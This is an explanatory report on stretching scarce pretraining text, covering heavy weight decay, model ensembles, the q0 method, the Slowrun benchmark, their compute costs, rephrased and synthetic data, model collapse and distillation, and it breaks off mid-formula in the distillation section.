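Under weight decay, a parameter stays large only if many passages keep pushing it up, so the model learns general patterns more readily than one-off wording. Developers usually set weight decay to 0.1, the value OpenAI used for GPT-3. For each model size, Kim and colleagues searched for the best combination of weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs. The best weight decay was 0.8 for the smallest model and 3.2 for the two largest, about 30 times the usual value. The best number of epochs also doubled.

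When the team used the smallest model's best weight decay for all the larger ones, instead of searching separately for each size, loss no longer fell steadily with size. Researchers who skip the separate searches could easily conclude that large models are useless on small corpora.

With the right settings, loss fell smoothly as models grew:

L = 3.43 + 0.05·N^(-1.02)

Each doubling of N, the number of parameters in billions, removes about half of the remaining gap between the loss and 3.43, the estimated best loss for a single model of unlimited size. The exponent for model size is only about 0.35 in the Chinchilla law, so loss approaches its limit much more slowly there as models grow.

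### Many models instead of one

An ensemble reaches a lower loss than a single model of unlimited size. Kim and colleagues trained several models of the same size on the same text, changing only the random starting parameters and the order of the text, and averaged their predictions. Three models of 300 million parameters together had a loss below 3.43, the estimate for a single model of unlimited size. With an unlimited number of these models, the estimated loss was 3.34.

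The team explains this with a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li. Text often contains several clues to the next token, and a single model tends to rely on one of them, while separately trained models pick up different ones. Training the models separately seems to be essential, because ten models trained jointly, as one network, improved on a single model by only 0.02. Kim and colleagues therefore doubt that mixture-of-experts models, which train all their sub-networks together, get the same benefit.

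An ensemble works best when its members are slightly overfitted. When each model is trained for twice as many epochs with half the weight decay, it does worse alone, but the models differ more and the ensemble's estimated loss falls from 3.34 to 3.27. Making the models larger as well gives the lowest estimate, 3.17.

The multiplier follows from these losses, with the same exponent of 0.235 as before and a floor of 1.93, near the middle of the team's fitted range:

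((3.75 − 1.93)/(3.17 − 1.93))^(1/0.235) ≈ 5.1

The team's published figure, from its own curve, is 5.17, so the standard recipe would need about a billion tokens to match the best ensemble trained on 200 million.

| Recipe on 200 million tokens | Loss | Data-efficiency multiplier | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best standard model | 3.75 | 1 | Trained |
| One 1.4-billion-parameter model, heavy weight decay | about 3.46 | 2.09 | Trained |
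| One model of unlimited size | 3.43 | 2.29 | Extrapolated |
| Five 1.4-billion-parameter models | about 3.26 | 3.75 | Trained |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 3.17 | 5.17 | Extrapolated |

The two approximate losses are back-calculated from the multipliers. The standard recipe in the first row already repeats its text several times, so these gains are beyond what ordinary repetition provides.

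The 3.75 figure is the safest to use because the team trained that ensemble. The 5.17 figure depends on two curves, one fitted to the number of models and the other to their size, with four or five points each. Refitting the single-model curve with different random seeds moved its estimate by up to 0.02, which would change a multiplier of this size by about 7%. The team did not test the stacked curves this way and advises readers to treat them as rough.

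### Distilling the ensemble into one model

An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one of them. Kim and colleagues removed most of that extra compute by distillation. They had eight 300-million-parameter models generate 10 billion tokens of text, then trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of 90% generated text and 10% real text. The ensemble had a loss of 3.32, the best ordinary model of that size 3.57, and the new model 3.36. The new model therefore kept 83% of the ensemble's gain with an eighth of the parameters. By the same formula as before, the standard recipe would need about 2.8 times as much text to match it.

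The real text in the mixture was essential. In a separate test with a single teacher, a student trained only on generated text had a loss of 4.07, worse than its teacher's 3.71. When half of the training tokens were real, the student reached 3.44, beating its teacher even though both were the same size and had learned from the same 200 million real tokens.

Benchmark scores improved along with the losses. The best ensemble scored about 9% higher than the best standard model on three benchmarks of simple science questions and physical common sense.

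The study's largest multiplier comes from a different setting, continued training of Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on mathematical text. An ordinary run on 73 billion tokens raised the model's average score on three mathematics benchmarks from 24.3% to 39.2%. Eight models, each trained for four epochs on the same 4 billion tokens, scored 40.6% together, so the team claims a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. That figure is too high, because the 73-billion-token run used a larger batch size (more text per parameter update). The smaller batch alone raised the score of a 4-billion-token run from 30.6% to 34.5%, and it would probably have helped the long run too.

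In this setting, averaging the parameters of the eight models into a single model also worked. The averaged model scored 41.3% and took no more compute to run than one of the eight. Averaging failed badly for models trained from scratch, probably because separately trained networks arrange what they learn in incompatible ways.

### The Slowrun benchmark

In February 2026 the research company Q Labs turned this setting into a public contest, *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026). The contest gives entrants 100 million tokens of FineWeb, a filtered web corpus, and ranks them by loss on held-out text. Three tracks limit entrants to 15 minutes, one hour or two hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, and an almost unlimited track allows up to 64 chips for a week.

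Converting a loss into an amount of text requires a reference curve. A later Q Labs paper provides one, based on nanochat models of three sizes trained on 100 million to 2 billion tokens. The table applies that curve to records from the unlimited track.

| Date in 2026 | Main change | Loss | Chip-hours | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | One model with 2.7 billion parameters and heavy weight decay | 3.402 | 6 | 3.9 |
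| 27 February | Ensemble of eight such models | 3.264 | 54 | 5.2 |
| 7 March | Each model also learns from the one trained before it | 3.126 | 128 | 8.0 |
| 19 March | Larger models that reuse some layers | 3.045 | 704 | 10.1 |
| 23 April | More models and several small improvements | 3.001 | 2,176 | 12.1 |

Q Labs first announced lower multipliers, 2.4 and then 5.5, probably because it used a different baseline. By 19 March it was claiming a tenfold gain for an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total, which agrees with the table.

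Reusing layers, which Q Labs calls looping, deepens the network without adding parameters. The model passes each token through layers 15 to 24 five times before the final layers.

The one-hour track separates the effect of better methods from that of more compute. Between February and late April, entrants lowered its loss from 3.402 to 3.195 through 19 improvements, none of which needed more than an hour on the eight chips. On the reference curve, the multiplier rose from 3.9 to 6.1, so two months of better methods alone had the same effect as about 1.6 times as much text. The improvements included reshuffling the text before every epoch, averaging the parameters from late in training, and adding a loss for predicting the token after next. Researchers had little reason to look for such gains while text was plentiful, and they probably found the easiest ones first.

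### How q0 works

The best published result on this benchmark is a multiplier of 12.9, reported in *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, June 2026), a paper mostly from Q Labs. An ordinary ensemble trains every member from scratch and gives each an equal vote. The q0 method changes both practices and also makes the members learn from one another.

The method starts by collecting many models from one training run, which it divides into cycles of two epochs. In each cycle, the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step, starts high and falls to 8% of its peak, while weight decay rises from 70% of its peak to 100%. The parameters change widely early in the cycle and settle into a good solution by the end, when the method saves a snapshot of the model. Then the learning rate jumps back up, and a little random noise added to the parameters pushes the model towards a different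 solution. The main experiment used a 1.8-billion-parameter model and two separate runs of 64 cycles each, which produced 128 snapshots in 256 epochs.

Each snapshot also learns from the previous one, which Mandal and colleagues call chain distillation. After the first eight cycles, the training loss becomes

(1 − α)·(error on the actual next token) + α·T²·KL(previous snapshot, current model)

KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are, α is 0.45, and T is 1.2, which flattens both distributions slightly. The previous snapshot makes each example more informative because it shows which other tokens would have been plausible, while the actual text shows only which token came next. Without chain distillation, the loss after 256 epochs was 3.028 instead of 3.003, which lowers the multiplier from 12.0 to about 10.8.

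The last step gives the snapshots different weights in the final prediction:

p = w₁·p₁ + w₂·p₂ + … + w₁₂₈·p₁₂₈

The weights add up to one, and the team fits them on about 132,000 tokens that no snapshot has trained on. To run a smaller ensemble, a developer keeps only the snapshots with the largest weights. These are often not the best snapshots individually. Of the eight with the largest weights, only two were among the eight with the lowest loss, and the other six presumably got right what those two got wrong.

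With these changes, q0 needed 56 epochs to match an ensemble of eight ordinary models that had trained for 256 epochs in total. When the team limited q0 to eight snapshots, it needed 67 epochs. The 12.9 figure comes from a longer experiment with five runs and 960 epochs. Each result comes from a single experiment, and the team tuned the settings on the same held-out text it used to report results, so the results are probably slightly optimistic.

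Mandal and colleagues also report a multiplier of 16 based on benchmark accuracy, but it is much less reliable. The nanochat models averaged 64.3% whether trained on 1.0 or 1.2 billion tokens, so a tiny difference in accuracy corresponds to a large difference in text. The longest q0 experiment scored 66.0%, against 64.4% for the ordinary ensemble, and each benchmark has a standard error of about one percentage point.

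### What the missing text costs in compute

By C = 6·N·D, with repeats included in D, the 256-epoch experiment took

6 × 1.8 billion × 100 million × 256 ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP

With about 100 million tokens of text, the system reached the same loss as a nanochat model trained on 1.2 billion fresh tokens, according to the reference curve. If the best nanochat model for that amount of text was the largest of the three sizes, which probably has about one billion parameters, training it for one pass takes about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. On that assumption, making up for the missing 1.1 billion tokens took nearly 40 times as much training compute.

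Because of looping, each token passes through 70 layers instead of 30, and the previous snapshot also has to process the text. Together these roughly triple the compute, to about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and raise the true factor to more than 100. The table leaves this extra compute out of every row. Its first two rows are ordinary single runs that Mandal and colleagues trained for comparison.

| Epochs on 100 million tokens | Loss | Multiplier | Compute (FLOP) | Compute relative to one pass over the equivalent fresh text |
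|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, single model | 3.802 | 2.3 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 0.8 |
| 4, single model | 3.365 | 4.0 | 4.3 × 10¹⁸ | 1.8 |
| 56, q0 | 3.048 | 10.0 | 6.0 × 10¹⁹ | 10 |
| 256, q0 | 3.003 | 12.0 | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 38 |
| 960, q0 | 2.987 | 12.9 | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 134 |

Part of the multiplier comes from better design and training settings rather than extra compute. In the first row, the Q Labs model after a single epoch already matches the nanochat baseline trained on 2.3 times as much text. Most developers would repeat scarce text about four times anyway. Compared with the four-epoch run, the best q0 result is equivalent to having about 3.2 times as much text (12.9/4.0), close to the 3.75 that Kim and colleagues reached with five models. The two projects used different corpora, tokenizers and optimisers, so their agreement is the best reason to trust a figure of three to four on small corpora.

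Extra compute replaces less text as total compute grows. Going from 4 to 56 epochs took 14 times the compute and raised the data efficiency multiplier 2.5-fold, so a tenfold increase in compute had about the same effect as 2.2 times the text. Going from 56 to 960 epochs took 17 times the compute but raised the multiplier only 1.3-fold, so a tenfold increase had about the same effect as 1.2 times the text.

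Kim and colleagues' results give a similar early rate. Their best standard model took about 2.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and their five-model ensemble took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ if each member trained for 16 epochs, as their usual rule implies. The ensemble therefore used 47 times the compute for the effect of 3.75 times the text, or about 2.2 times the text for each tenfold increase in compute. Even with fresh text, a compute-optimal developer who uses 3.75 times as many tokens needs 3.75² ≈ 14 times the compute, because the model grows too. In this range, doing without the extra text takes only about three times as much compute as training on it.

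### Would it work with trillions of tokens?

Kim and colleagues argue that the gain does not depend on the size of the corpus. They repeated their experiments with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, and at every size the estimated gain over the standard recipe was about twofold for single models and about fivefold for ensembles. The laws they fitted for the three recipes also had nearly the same floor and exponent, as a constant multiplier requires. At a constant number of parameters per token, the best weight decay stayed near 0.8 and the best number of epochs near 16.

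This is reasonable evidence, but it covers only an eightfold range of corpus sizes, and a corpus of 10 trillion tokens is about 6,000 times larger than the largest one tested. Q Labs has worked only with 100 million tokens and calls the behaviour at larger scale an open question.

The number of parameters per token is a bigger obstacle than the size of the corpus. The large gains come from models with between 1.5 and 18 parameters for each unique token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters and 33 trillion training tokens, has 0.05. The single-model formula from Kim and colleagues shows how much this matters. At 200 million tokens it gives these multipliers over the best standard model:

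- 7 parameters per token: 2.1
- 3 parameters per token: 1.8
- 1.5 parameters per token: 1.4
- 0.75 parameters per token: about 1

At 0.75 parameters per token the gain has disappeared. Ensembles don't solve the problem, since even an unlimited number of the smallest models, with 0.75 parameters per token each, did worse than one very large model. A model with 0.05 parameters per token is far too small to memorise its corpus, so heavier weight decay has little memorisation to prevent, and the developer does better by building a larger model.

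Compute growth will raise this ratio once text stops growing. With 10 trillion unique tokens, four epochs and the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, a developer can train a model of about 2 trillion parameters, or 0.2 per token. Copying the recipes of Kim and colleagues at that corpus size would take much more:

- One model with 7 parameters per token, trained for 8 epochs: 3.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 67 times Grok 4, for a multiplier of about 2.1
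- Five such models, trained for 16 epochs each: 3.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 670 times Grok 4, for a multiplier of about 3.75

If training compute kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, a single run could reach the first budget in early 2028 and the second in the second half of 2029. For a corpus of 100 trillion unique tokens, about the estimated public stock, both budgets are 100 times larger. At that rate, a run would reach them almost three years later, but limits on electricity and chips will probably have slowed growth by then. The multiplier of 12.9 would take even longer to reach, because at 10 trillion tokens even the 256-epoch version of q0 would take about 2.8 × 10³⁰ FLOP, not counting looping and distillation.

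These dates assume that the multipliers carry over at a constant ratio, which nobody has tested on a large corpus. Mandal and colleagues tested only a corpus of 100 million tokens. A useful test could train five models with 100 billion parameters each for 16 epochs on 100 billion tokens. This would take about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 1% of Grok 4's compute.

The models would also be too large to use directly. At seven parameters per token, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens would have 70 trillion parameters, 44 times as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and an ensemble would multiply that by its number of members. The developer would have to distil them into something smaller. The student that kept 83% of the gain still had 1.5 parameters per real token, while a commercial model trained on 10 trillion tokens would probably have well under one. Mandal and colleagues did not distil their ensemble, so their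 figure of 12.9 applies only to a developer willing to run many snapshots for every token of output.

For the next few years, extra compute should therefore improve little on plain repetition for the largest general corpora, perhaps by a multiplier between 1 and 2. It can help much sooner with small, specialised collections, such as the mathematical text in the Llama experiment. That experiment's 3-billion-parameter model had 0.75 parameters for every new token, and eight runs took very little compute compared with the original pretraining.

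## Can rewritten or generated text stretch the supply?

Instead of training on the same text again, a developer can have a model write new text, which takes little compute. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues had a 1.7-billion-parameter model rewrite web pages at about 9,200 tokens a second on each Nvidia H100 chip. At that speed, 100,000 chips would write 10 trillion tokens in about three hours. It is much less clear how much a model learns from such text beyond what it could learn from the original pages. That depends partly on whether the model writing the text starts from a whole document, a bare topic, or several related documents.

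### Rephrasing existing documents

*Rephrasing the Web* (Maini et al., 2024) introduced rephrasing for pretraining, in a method called WRAP. A developer gives a web page to a small instruction-following model and asks for the same content in another style, such as an encyclopedia article or a set of questions and answers. The developer then pretrains on a mix of the output and ordinary web text. The generator can be small because the page supplies the facts, and the variety of web pages keeps the output varied. *WRAP++* (2026), which describes a later variant, reports that the original method sped up pretraining about threefold.

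Later projects changed the prompts and the source pages. Nvidia rewrote two trillion tokens for its Nemotron-CC corpus with five prompts that ask for question-and-answer pairs, a condensed version, a Wikipedia-style paraphrase, a textbook-style passage or a list of facts. ReWire rewrites pages that a quality filter would discard, and its generator plans each rewrite before producing it in the original author's voice. DatologyAI, which sells data curation, describes a method in *BeyondWeb* (2025) that combines many changes of format and style. It also lists Kimi K2, Qwen2.5, Grok and GPT-5 as models whose developers report heavy use of rephrasing or clear gains from it.

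DatologyAI trained models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on mixtures of 60% web text and 40% synthetic text. With BeyondWeb as the synthetic text, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 63.7% on 14 benchmarks, against 56.6% when trained on web text alone. It matched the web-only model after 23.2 billion tokens instead of 180 billion, or 7.7 times fewer tokens. This overstates the benefit of rephrasing, because the web text was RedPajama, a barely filtered corpus, while BeyondWeb rephrased the best part of DCLM, a much cleaner one. Compared with a mixture containing Nemotron-CC's best synthetic text, BeyondWeb needed 2.7 times fewer tokens.

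Niklaus and colleagues tested the older methods under equal conditions. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half of them synthetic and half from FineWeb pages that a classifier had rated as educational. A model trained on the FineWeb pages alone averaged 11.8 points out of 100 on 12 benchmarks. Text generated with seven of the eight older prompts raised this score, and text from the eighth left it unchanged. But a model trained only on unrewritten web pages from DCLM scored 13.8, and only the question-and-answer prompt clearly beat that, with 14.6. Most of the older prompts therefore helped no more than choosing better web pages would have.

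Four new prompts, which turn a page into a mathematics problem, a table, a list of frequently asked questions or a tutorial, did better, scoring between 14.3 and 15.3. With a better generator, the table prompt reached 17.2. But the gains came mostly from reading comprehension and factual questions, and the models scored below DCLM on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. Niklaus and colleagues warn that part of the improvement may come from text that resembles the benchmarks.

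### Writing new text from topics

A generator can also write without a source document. The developer gives it a topic, an audience and a format, and it produces a textbook chapter or a story from what it learned in training. Microsoft popularized this approach with its Phi models. The early ones had fewer than 2 billion parameters, learned from both generated textbooks and web text, and beat models up to ten times larger, according to *BeyondWeb*. Cosmopedia, an open dataset that imitates this approach, contains 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories written by one of Mistral's models.

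In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) compared rewritten and generated text at Meta. They trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter generator either rephrased Common Crawl pages or wrote textbooks on topics picked from those pages.

When rephrased pages made up a third of the training text, models reached the same loss with a fifth to a tenth as many tokens at large budgets. Models trained on one-third textbooks beat those trained on plain web text only after about 20 billion tokens, and models trained on two-thirds textbooks never did. Training entirely on textbooks gave notably worse results than training on web text. The best share of rephrased text settled near 30%, while small runs did best with less than 5% textbooks.

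The baseline was also weak, because the Common Crawl text was unfiltered and the held-out text came largely from The Pile, which draws on curated sources. Rephrasing a messy page into clear English removes advertisements and broken formatting, as a filter does, so part of the fivefold to tenfold saving probably comes from this cleaning.

Kang and colleagues also cite the Phi-4 report, in which Microsoft found that textbook-style text particularly helped reasoning in long training runs, when more web text was adding little. Microsoft also acknowledged weaker factual grounding and a higher risk of invented facts. DatologyAI's results suggest that much of the benefit comes from condensing information. It trained 1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens, half of them synthetic. The average score was 47.1% with Cosmopedia text, 46.7% with simple summaries of web pages, and 45.5% when the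 real text was repeated.

### Linking related documents

Rephrasing handles one page at a time, so it misses connections between pages. The *WRAP++* method follows web links to find related entities, such as a scientist and a discovery, and has a model write new text about how they are connected. Synthetic continued pretraining applies a similar idea to a small collection of documents. The generator writes many passages relating the entities in the collection to one another, and an existing model continues its pretraining on them. Kang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yang and others in which plain rephrasing soon stopped helping in this setting.

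Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, did this without any outside generator:

1. They pretrained a 3-billion-parameter model on a fixed corpus and searched the corpus for pairs of similar documents, such as a research paper and the code that implements it.
2. They trained the same model to write the second document of a pair when given the first.
3. They gave it documents from the corpus, collected the new ones it wrote, and trained a fresh model on the real and synthetic text together.

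The model wrote new documents instead of paraphrasing its sources. It used a page of reviews of San Diego coffee houses to write an essay about espresso machines and a promotional article comparing the city with New York.

The smaller experiment had a corpus of 10 billion tokens, and each run processed 200 billion. In the bootstrapped run, 75 billion of those were synthetic, and average accuracy on six question-answering benchmarks was 2.3 points higher than in a run that repeated the corpus 20 times. A run on 200 billion fresh tokens scored 5.5 points higher than the repeated run, so the synthetic text gave 42% of the benefit of having 20 times as much real text. In a larger experiment, which had 50 billion real tokens and processed a trillion, 125 billion of them synthetic, the share was 48%.

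Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, was less encouraging. On held-out web text, the synthetic documents gave about half as much improvement as fresh text in the smaller experiment, but only a sixth as much in the larger one (0.02 out of 0.12). The baseline may also be too weak, because its 20 epochs were probably too many. The smaller experiment had 3.3 unique tokens per parameter, and at a similar ratio Chai and Xiong's plain recipe did best with about four epochs. The bootstrapped run repeated the real text only 12.5 times, which may account for part of its advantage.

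### Gains over well-repeated text

A developer who has run short of text will already have filtered it and repeated it a few times, so rewriting has to improve on that to be useful. Two 2026 studies compared rewriting with training on filtered, repeated text.

In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) trained models of 400 million to 2 billion parameters on DCLM text, with two unique tokens per parameter. The baseline repeated the text until the loss on a separate reference set stopped improving. Their method, SynPro, uses a generator with about one billion parameters to rephrase each page and to turn it into questions, comparisons or explanations. Reinforcement learning rewards the generator for good writing, fidelity to the source, and text that the model being trained has not yet learned well. When that model stops improving, Yu and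 Xiong update the generator and produce a new batch.

With 4 billion real tokens, the 2-billion-parameter model scored as well on nine benchmarks as one trained on 73.9 billion fresh tokens. The repetition baseline matched a model trained on 21.8 billion, so the multiplier over repetition was 3.4. It was 3.7 for the 1.1-billion-parameter model and 5.2 for the smallest one with the same ratio of text to parameters.

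These figures depend heavily on question-answering benchmarks. With rewriting, the largest model scored 47.3% on CommonsenseQA, compared with 41.7% with fresh text. On HellaSwag, which depends more on predicting ordinary prose, rewriting closed only 42% of the gap between repeated and fresh text. When synthetic tokens improve scores more than fresh ones, the model has probably learned something about answering questions as well as the content of the page.

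*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) reports the strictest test. The team again used 200 million real tokens and a 300-million-parameter model whose epochs and weight decay they had already tuned, and measured loss on held-out text from the same web corpus. Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters rewrote each page 32 times as an encyclopedia article, producing about 3.7 billion synthetic tokens. Loss fell from 3.55 to 3.41, which corresponds to a data-efficiency multiplier of 1.48, and further rewrites seemed unlikely to help much.

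Joining all the rewrites of a page into one long document, with the original at the end, raised the multiplier to 1.64. Having the generator instead insert explanations between the parts of a page, showing how each part follows from the text before it, raised it to 1.80. Both changes let the model train about five times longer before it overfitted. The gains from rewriting also add to those from ensembles. Rewriting lowered the estimated loss of an unlimited ensemble by at least 0.12, equivalent to having about 1.5 times as much text under the loss formula from the previous sections.

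| Study | Model size | Text in the baseline | Measure | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BeyondWeb* | 8 billion | Fresh, lightly filtered | 14 benchmarks | 7.7 |
| Kang and colleagues | up to 3 billion | Fresh, unfiltered | Loss on mixed text | 5 to 10 |
| Yu and Xiong | 2 billion | Filtered, repeated until it stopped helping | 9 benchmarks | 3.4 |
| Kim and colleagues | 300 million | Filtered, repeated, heavy weight decay | Loss on similar web text | 1.5 to 1.8 |

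The multiplier shrinks as the baseline improves and as the test gets closer to ordinary text. The first two rows also include gains from cleaner text.

Gains from rewritten or generated text persist in larger models, as far as anyone has tested. DatologyAI's advantage over web text was 6.7 points at 1 billion parameters and 7.1 at 8 billion. Niklaus and colleagues found a gain of about five points at every size from 500 million to 6.2 billion. Kim and colleagues found that a model five times larger gained more from the same synthetic text. But when Kang and colleagues held the text at 50 billion tokens and extrapolated their curves to larger models, the benefit of textbooks shrank, and larger models did better with a smaller share of rephrased text.

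The ratio of parameters to unique tokens matters more for frontier training, as it did for ensembles. Kim and colleagues used 1.5 parameters per unique token, and Yu and Xiong used 0.5. The larger bootstrapped experiment used 0.06, close to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 0.05, and its improvement on web text was small. For the largest general corpora, a multiplier of 1.2 to 1.8 over good repetition seems a reasonable guess. If demand keeps growing at its past rate, even 1.8 would delay the shortage by only about eight months.

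Rewriting could also recover pages that filters now discard. When Niklaus and colleagues replaced half of a model's high-quality text with rephrased low-quality pages, its score rose from 11.8 to 13.0. Using rephrased high-quality pages instead raised it to 14.3. In DatologyAI's version of this test, rephrasing low-quality pages gave about five-sixths of the gain from rephrasing high-quality ones. If 20% of web text is usable now, which is within Villalobos and colleagues' range, and rewriting made half of the rest usable, the supply would triple. That estimate is optimistic because much of the discarded text is duplicated or has nothing worth rewriting.

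### Can rewriting add information?

There is a mathematical argument that synthetic text can't help. Let X be the facts about the world, T the training corpus, and S the text written by a generator that learned only from T. Then S can depend on X only through T, and the data processing inequality of information theory gives

I(X; T, S) = I(X; T)

Here I is mutual information, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The corpus and the synthetic text together contain no more information about the world than the corpus alone. If a town's population appears nowhere in the corpus, the generator can only guess it. In the smaller bootstrapped experiment, 15.1% of the synthetic documents contained factual errors, compared with 1.8% of real ones. With five times as much real text, the synthetic error rate fell to 8.7%.

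The equation limits how much information is available, but ordinary training extracts only part of it, as Kim and colleagues' ensembles showed. Rewriting uses compute to put the rest into a form that the training algorithm can learn from more easily. A page may state a fact once, in an awkward sentence. A model that sees the fact in several forms is more likely to learn it and less likely to memorise the sentence.

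Yang and colleagues give a more formal explanation for related documents. They assume that an author starts from a concept c, such as a type of neural network, and writes a document d about it. Ordinary pretraining treats every document as independent. A model that must write document d₂ after reading d₁ has to learn

P(d₂ | d₁) = ∫ P(d₂ | c)·P(c | d₁) dc

To do this, the generator must infer the concept behind the first document and express it in a new way. The corpus already contained the link between the two documents, but ordinary pretraining gave the model no incentive to learn it. The experiment is the best evidence for this reply, because the generator was trained only on the corpus and the synthetic text still helped.

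The equation no longer applies if the generator was trained on more text than the student, because S then contains information that is not in T. Most of the experiments above used such a generator. Llama 3.1 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times the real text in Kim and colleagues' experiment. In a DatologyAI test, adding a model's continuations of 10 billion tokens of real text worked as well as adding 10 billion fresh tokens, but DatologyAI acknowledges that the generator may have supplied facts from its own training. A developer who has already trained on the whole usable web has no generator trained on more text than that.

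Some evidence suggests that outside knowledge matters little for rephrasing. Larger generators usually know more, but Niklaus and colleagues found little or no benefit from generators above 1 billion parameters, and in Kang and colleagues' tests a 70-billion-parameter generator did no better than one with 8 billion. When Yu and Xiong removed the reward for faithfulness, their generator added more of its own material and the multiplier fell from 5.2 to 2.1. Kim and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Llama 3.1 improved on a factual task by training on its own rephrasings.

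However, even the smallest useful generators were trained on far more text than their students, so these tests can't rule out that the generators pass on some general skill with language. Topic-based writing is a clearer case of transfer because the facts in a generated textbook come from the generator. The student then needs less human text, but the generator doesn't.

### Model collapse

Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" for the decline that occurs when each generation of a model trains on the previous generation's output. Rare words and facts disappear first. If an expression occurs in one of every million sentences, a sample of a million generated sentences has a 37% chance of missing it, and a model trained only on that sample is unlikely ever to use it. After several generations, the text is still fluent but much more uniform. *Reviewing Model Collapse and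 Countermeasures* (2026) reports that collapse typically appears within a few generations when each round includes too little new real data, and that it is inevitable when training uses only synthetic data.

Keeping real text in the mixture seems to prevent most of the harm. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes proofs that repeated training stays stable if the first model is accurate enough and the share of real data stays high in every generation. It also cites a contrary result by Dohmatob and colleagues, who found that collapse persists in mixtures. Kang and colleagues report that this happened with as little as 1% synthetic text. But the Dohmatob team's theory covers simplified regression models, and their experiment used a 124-million-parameter model and a corpus of simple stories.

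Kang and colleagues found no such damage from rephrased text in their own, much larger runs. Nearly every mixture had a lower fitted loss floor than unfiltered web text, although that text is a weak baseline because its quality is poor. Textbooks did show some of the predicted harm, with higher losses in small runs.

Rephrased text can still lose variety. Of 10,000 mathematics problems written by one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, 7,619 opened with the same word. Niklaus and colleagues found that when generators had more rigid output, models trained on their text tended to perform worse. All four of the formats they tested worked better when mixed with real text than alone. Yu and Xiong grouped pages by topic and checked whether rephrased versions stayed in the same group. Only 42.2% did when the generator wasn't trained for faithfulness, compared with 99.2% when it was. Even Yu and Xiong's best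 generator wrote slightly more predictable text than people do.

All these pretraining experiments cover a single round of synthetic text, so they can't show whether small losses accumulate when each model trains on text generated by the previous one. A developer who rewrites an archive knows which text is real and can control the mixture. Newly crawled pages are harder to manage because nobody labels the machine-written ones. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that earlier studies show how model collapse develops but don't offer a way to tell whether an unlabelled corpus is safe to use.

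*ForTIFAI* (2025) proposes a partial defence against model collapse that doesn't require labels for machine-written text. It ignores tokens that the model already predicts with high confidence during training, since many of them are likely to be machine-written. In the paper's experiments, models tolerated more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapse began.

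## How many tokens does a stronger teacher save?

Text written by a model gives a student model one token at each position, just as human text does. In distillation, the student also gets the teacher's probability for every token that could have come next. So it learns more from each token, but someone must first train the teacher, usually on a great deal of text.

### What the student learns from each token

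Distillation adds a second term to the ordinary prediction loss, as q0 did with its previous snapshot:

L = (1 − α)·L_text + α·KL(q, p)

L_text is the usual error on the next word, and KL compares the student's probabilities p with the teacher's probabilities q:

KL(q, p) = Σ qᵢ·ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary and is zero when the two distributions match. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how closely the student follows the teacher.

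Suppose the student model has to predict the last word of "She put the kettle on the counter". The table shows how each target corrects the student's score for four possible words. Each correction is the target probability minus the student's current probability.

| Next word | Student | Teacher | Correction from the page | Correction from the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stove | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
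| hob | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| counter | 0.3 | 0.2 | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| table | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

The ordinary loss is −ln(0.3) = 1.20 and the divergence is 0.10, so with α = 0.5 the combined loss is 0.65. Training on the page sharply raises the student's probability for "counter", which is already too high. Over many similar sentences, the corrections from the pages would average out to the teacher's, provided the teacher is right. But the student would need about 64 such sentences to estimate a probability of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.05 (0.2 × 0.8/0.05² = 64), while the teacher supplies all four probabilities at once.

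Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026), in *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, proved a version of this for generalized linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression. In these models, training on the teacher's predictions leads to the same final parameters as training on the real labels, but the student learns faster and with less random scatter because the teacher's predictions remove the noise in the individual labels.

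The team then trained the smallest GPT-2 on web text, with the next larger GPT-2 as the teacher. The distilled student reached a given loss in fewer steps on every sample of text, and it saved the most steps where the next word was hardest to predict. The last word of "Paris is the capital of France" is easy to predict, so a teacher has almost no noise to remove.

A strong teacher also predicts some tokens that the student misses. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (Lu and Liu, 2026) sorted about 500,000 tokens by whether the teacher, an ordinary student, both or neither ranked the correct token among the ten most likely. On the 2% to 5% of tokens that only the teacher got right, distillation improved the student's predictions by 30% to 40%. On the 2% to 4% that only the ordinary student got right, distillation made its predictions 55% to 65% worse. This is why most students did best with α below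 1.

### The measured saving

The largest controlled study is by Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, at Apple. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of web text and fitted a law of the form

L_S = L_T + g·(A·N^(-a) + B·D^(-b))^c

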